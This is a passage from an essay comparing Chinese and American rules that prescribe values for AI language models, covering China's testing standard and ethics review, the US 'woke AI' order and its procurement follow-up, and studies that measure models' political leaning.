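If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can require any provider to explain its data sources, labelling rules and algorithms. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and other laws may add more.

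### Testing for socialist values

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) sets numerical requirements for meeting the duty. It took effect in November 2025. It is nominally a recommended standard, but officials designed it to support the filing process. Companies including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft it.

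The standard lists 31 risks, including eight under violating socialist core values and nine under discrimination. Developers must reject a data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers nearly all of these risks. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must contain none of the 31. To check this, assessors use a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks under the first two headings. They also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

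The pass rate also contains a value judgement, because it counts every failure equally. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model that failed only the 50 about subverting the state would score 97.5 per cent, the same as a model that infringed copyright in 50 answers and failed nothing else. The authorities plainly don't regard these failures as equally serious, and providers must correct illegal content whatever their score.

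A chatbot must also discuss politics while avoiding the prohibited content, so a developer cannot comply by making it refuse all political questions. Assessors keep a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

### From ethical norms to ethics review

China's earlier guidance resembled that of other countries. In *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee told developers and users to respect "shared human values", promote fairness and keep AI under human control, but it specified no penalties.

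In April 2026 China's industry ministry and nine other government bodies issued trial rules on AI ethics review, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates in full. Universities, companies and other organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up a committee with expertise in technology, ethics and law. The committee has 30 days to approve a project, reject it or require changes. Among other things, it considers whether the project's risks and benefits are reasonably balanced and whether the criteria for choosing training data are reasonable.

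Outside experts must then re-examine a list of projects, including systems that can influence public opinion or "social consciousness" and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. Projects can skip this step if regulators already check the system's ethics under other rules, such as those on generative AI. A benefits algorithm that harmed people only financially might not be on the list.

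The committees' criteria do not mention socialist values, and much of the wording would fit a European framework. But in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, interpreted the draft to mean that committees would also confirm that technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The final rules do require compliance with China's constitution, which establishes the Party's leadership, so a committee has little room to question that value.

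Officials began testing the review system in selected regions in May, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The government has continued to enforce the content rules separately. In September the internet regulator announced that the providers of major chatbots, including Doubao and Qwen, had tightened their review of training data and output during a national campaign, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

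### The American order on "woke AI"

The *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may still sell other models to private customers.

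One complaint behind the order concerned a real fault. A developer had trained an image model to vary the race and sex of the people it depicted, and it produced historically false pictures of popes and Vikings. But the order also lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, and researchers study whether and where these exist. A justice department analyst might ask a model why arrest records are a poor measure of crime. A truthful answer could mention the statisticians who found systemic bias against Black people in such records, but a supplier might worry that the answer was ideological.

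The order prohibits developers from intentionally encoding ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers may satisfy this principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which partly resembles the value transparency that Nyrup and colleagues wanted. However, because the prohibition covers only values encoded "intentionally", it does not apply to values that nobody noticed, which British officials warn about when they write of "inadvertently" embedding a worldview.

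### From principle to contract

In December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, explained how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers every language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where it only encourages compliance. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum repeats the order's neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI", which remain in the order.

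Every supplier must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, such as the system prompt, results of political bias tests, or details of changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Those details could reveal how China's rules influenced a model. But many agencies buy through resellers, and OMB accepts that what they can learn depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and barely scrutinising existing contracts.

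The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, then tried to write the principles into a standard contract clause. Its first draft named DEI as a dogma that systems may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Suppliers complained that the term "unbiased AI principles" was too vague. One industry group argued that contractors who only pass on someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

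GSA mostly gave way in the final clause, effective from 19 October 2026. It dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and nearly every mention of the principles (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The order and memorandum remain in force, so agencies have the same duty as before but a weaker standard clause for carrying it out.

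| | China: 2023 measures | United States: order and memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI offered to the public | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Main exemption | Use that is not offered to the public | National security systems |
| Duty | Uphold core socialist values and avoid listed content | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
| Evidence of compliance | Security assessment and algorithm filing for influential services | Suppliers' documents, with more on request |
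| Sanctions | Warnings, orders to correct faults, suspension | Termination, with decommissioning costs charged to the supplier |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, with a testing standard and separate ethics review | Order in force with no end date; memorandum in force until 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise; GSA's clause is milder |

Neither government's prescription would determine which threshold the benefits agency should use. The Chinese measures don't apply to the agency's internal software, and the American ones mainly concern what language models write. Even if both applied, the agency could choose either threshold without violating socialist values or taking a partisan position.

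### Can a model be neutral?

The argument that neutrality is impossible starts from the fact that a model has to respond somehow. If a user asks whether the government should check benefit claims more strictly, the model could take a side by answering yes or no. It could list arguments for each position, but its developer has influenced which positions appear and how much space each one gets. It could decline to answer, which suits people who are content with the present rules. Developers also have to decide which questions should get a balanced answer. Most people would want one on the strictness of checks and a plain answer on whether slavery was wrong, but they disagree about many questions in between.

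Johnson's argument that no algorithm is free of values supports this conclusion, but it doesn't imply that all answers are equally partisan. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues accept that perfect neutrality is impossible and propose eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse to take a position, present several reasonable ones, or state its slant. A government could also use several models with different leanings, which would address the problem of one model serving every agency.

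This reply is convincing for much of what officials do. People expect a civil servant to brief ministers of any party fairly, and they can recognise a one-sided briefing even though nobody has written a perfectly neutral one. But presenting several positions doesn't help when the agency needs a decision. If a model explains both sides of the dispute over false flags and then recommends investigating the cleaner, it has applied one side's weighting.

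### Measuring a model's leaning

Researchers have measured political leaning in several ways, each assuming a different meaning of neutrality. In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived a slant. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted. This method measures perception, so an accurate answer counts as biased if enough people dislike what it implies.

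The developer Anthropic instead tested whether models give equally thorough and willing help with opposing political requests. In November 2025 it published results from 1,350 pairs, such as a request for an essay defending a Democratic policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, two Anthropic models in 94 and 95 per cent, and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 per cent. These results call for some caution because Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the grader, although its models did not score highest. The pairs also reflect American party politics, so a model could score perfectly and still favour views that both parties share.

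Moral leanings are harder to interpret. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models many forced choices between outcomes and calculated the values that best explained their choices. Those of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States. But the format didn't let the model answer that all lives matter equally, and it might never act on such a ranking when it summarises a file.

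Prescribed values may also measurably affect what models write. In September 2025 an American government testing centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The centre belongs to a rival government, and its test could not separate the effect of China's rules from that of Chinese training text. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the methods will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

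OMB suggests that agencies ask about tests on politically oriented topics, but an agency would learn more from testing a model on the agency's own work. A model that treats both parties fairly may still treat people with irregular earnings harshly. The benefits agency could take several hundred old files whose outcomes it knows, have investigators read either a model's summary or a colleague's, and count how many honest claimants they would investigate after reading each kind.

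### Should governments prescribe values?

An elected government has a good claim to set values for its own administration. If it doesn't, the preferences of the developer, whom no voter chose, will prevail by default. Critics can also read and challenge a published order, and a successor can repeal it. Americans who dislike the order can vote against the party behind it and meanwhile buy whichever model they prefer.

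China's measures have a much weaker claim of this kind. They apply to chatbots offered to the general public, and voters there cannot replace the ruling party in a competitive election. The measures also shield the prescribed values from challenge by requiring providers to prevent their services from producing content that incites people to overthrow the system those values support. Defenders can point out that the same measures prohibit discrimination and protect privacy, aims most governments share. But a government could adopt those provisions without the ban on political dissent.

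Prescription can cut debate short in a democracy as well. Congress did not vote on the American order, and calling its principles "unbiased" obscures the fact that listing systemic racism as a dogma takes a side. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal research institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Suppliers who risk losing a contract have an incentive to avoid any subject that an official might consider ideological. If they train one model for all their customers, that caution will also affect people who never deal with the government. GSA's milder clause reduces the risk but does not remove it, because officials alone decide what counts as ideological content when they test a model.

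A government could keep most of the advantages of prescription by being more specific and more open to challenge. For example, a minister might require software that summarises benefit files to separate established facts from suspicions, and not to recommend suspending payments. Officials could test both requirements, claimants could understand them, and parliament could debate whether they were too strict. Someone would have to write such directions for each service, which is slower than issuing two principles for the whole government.
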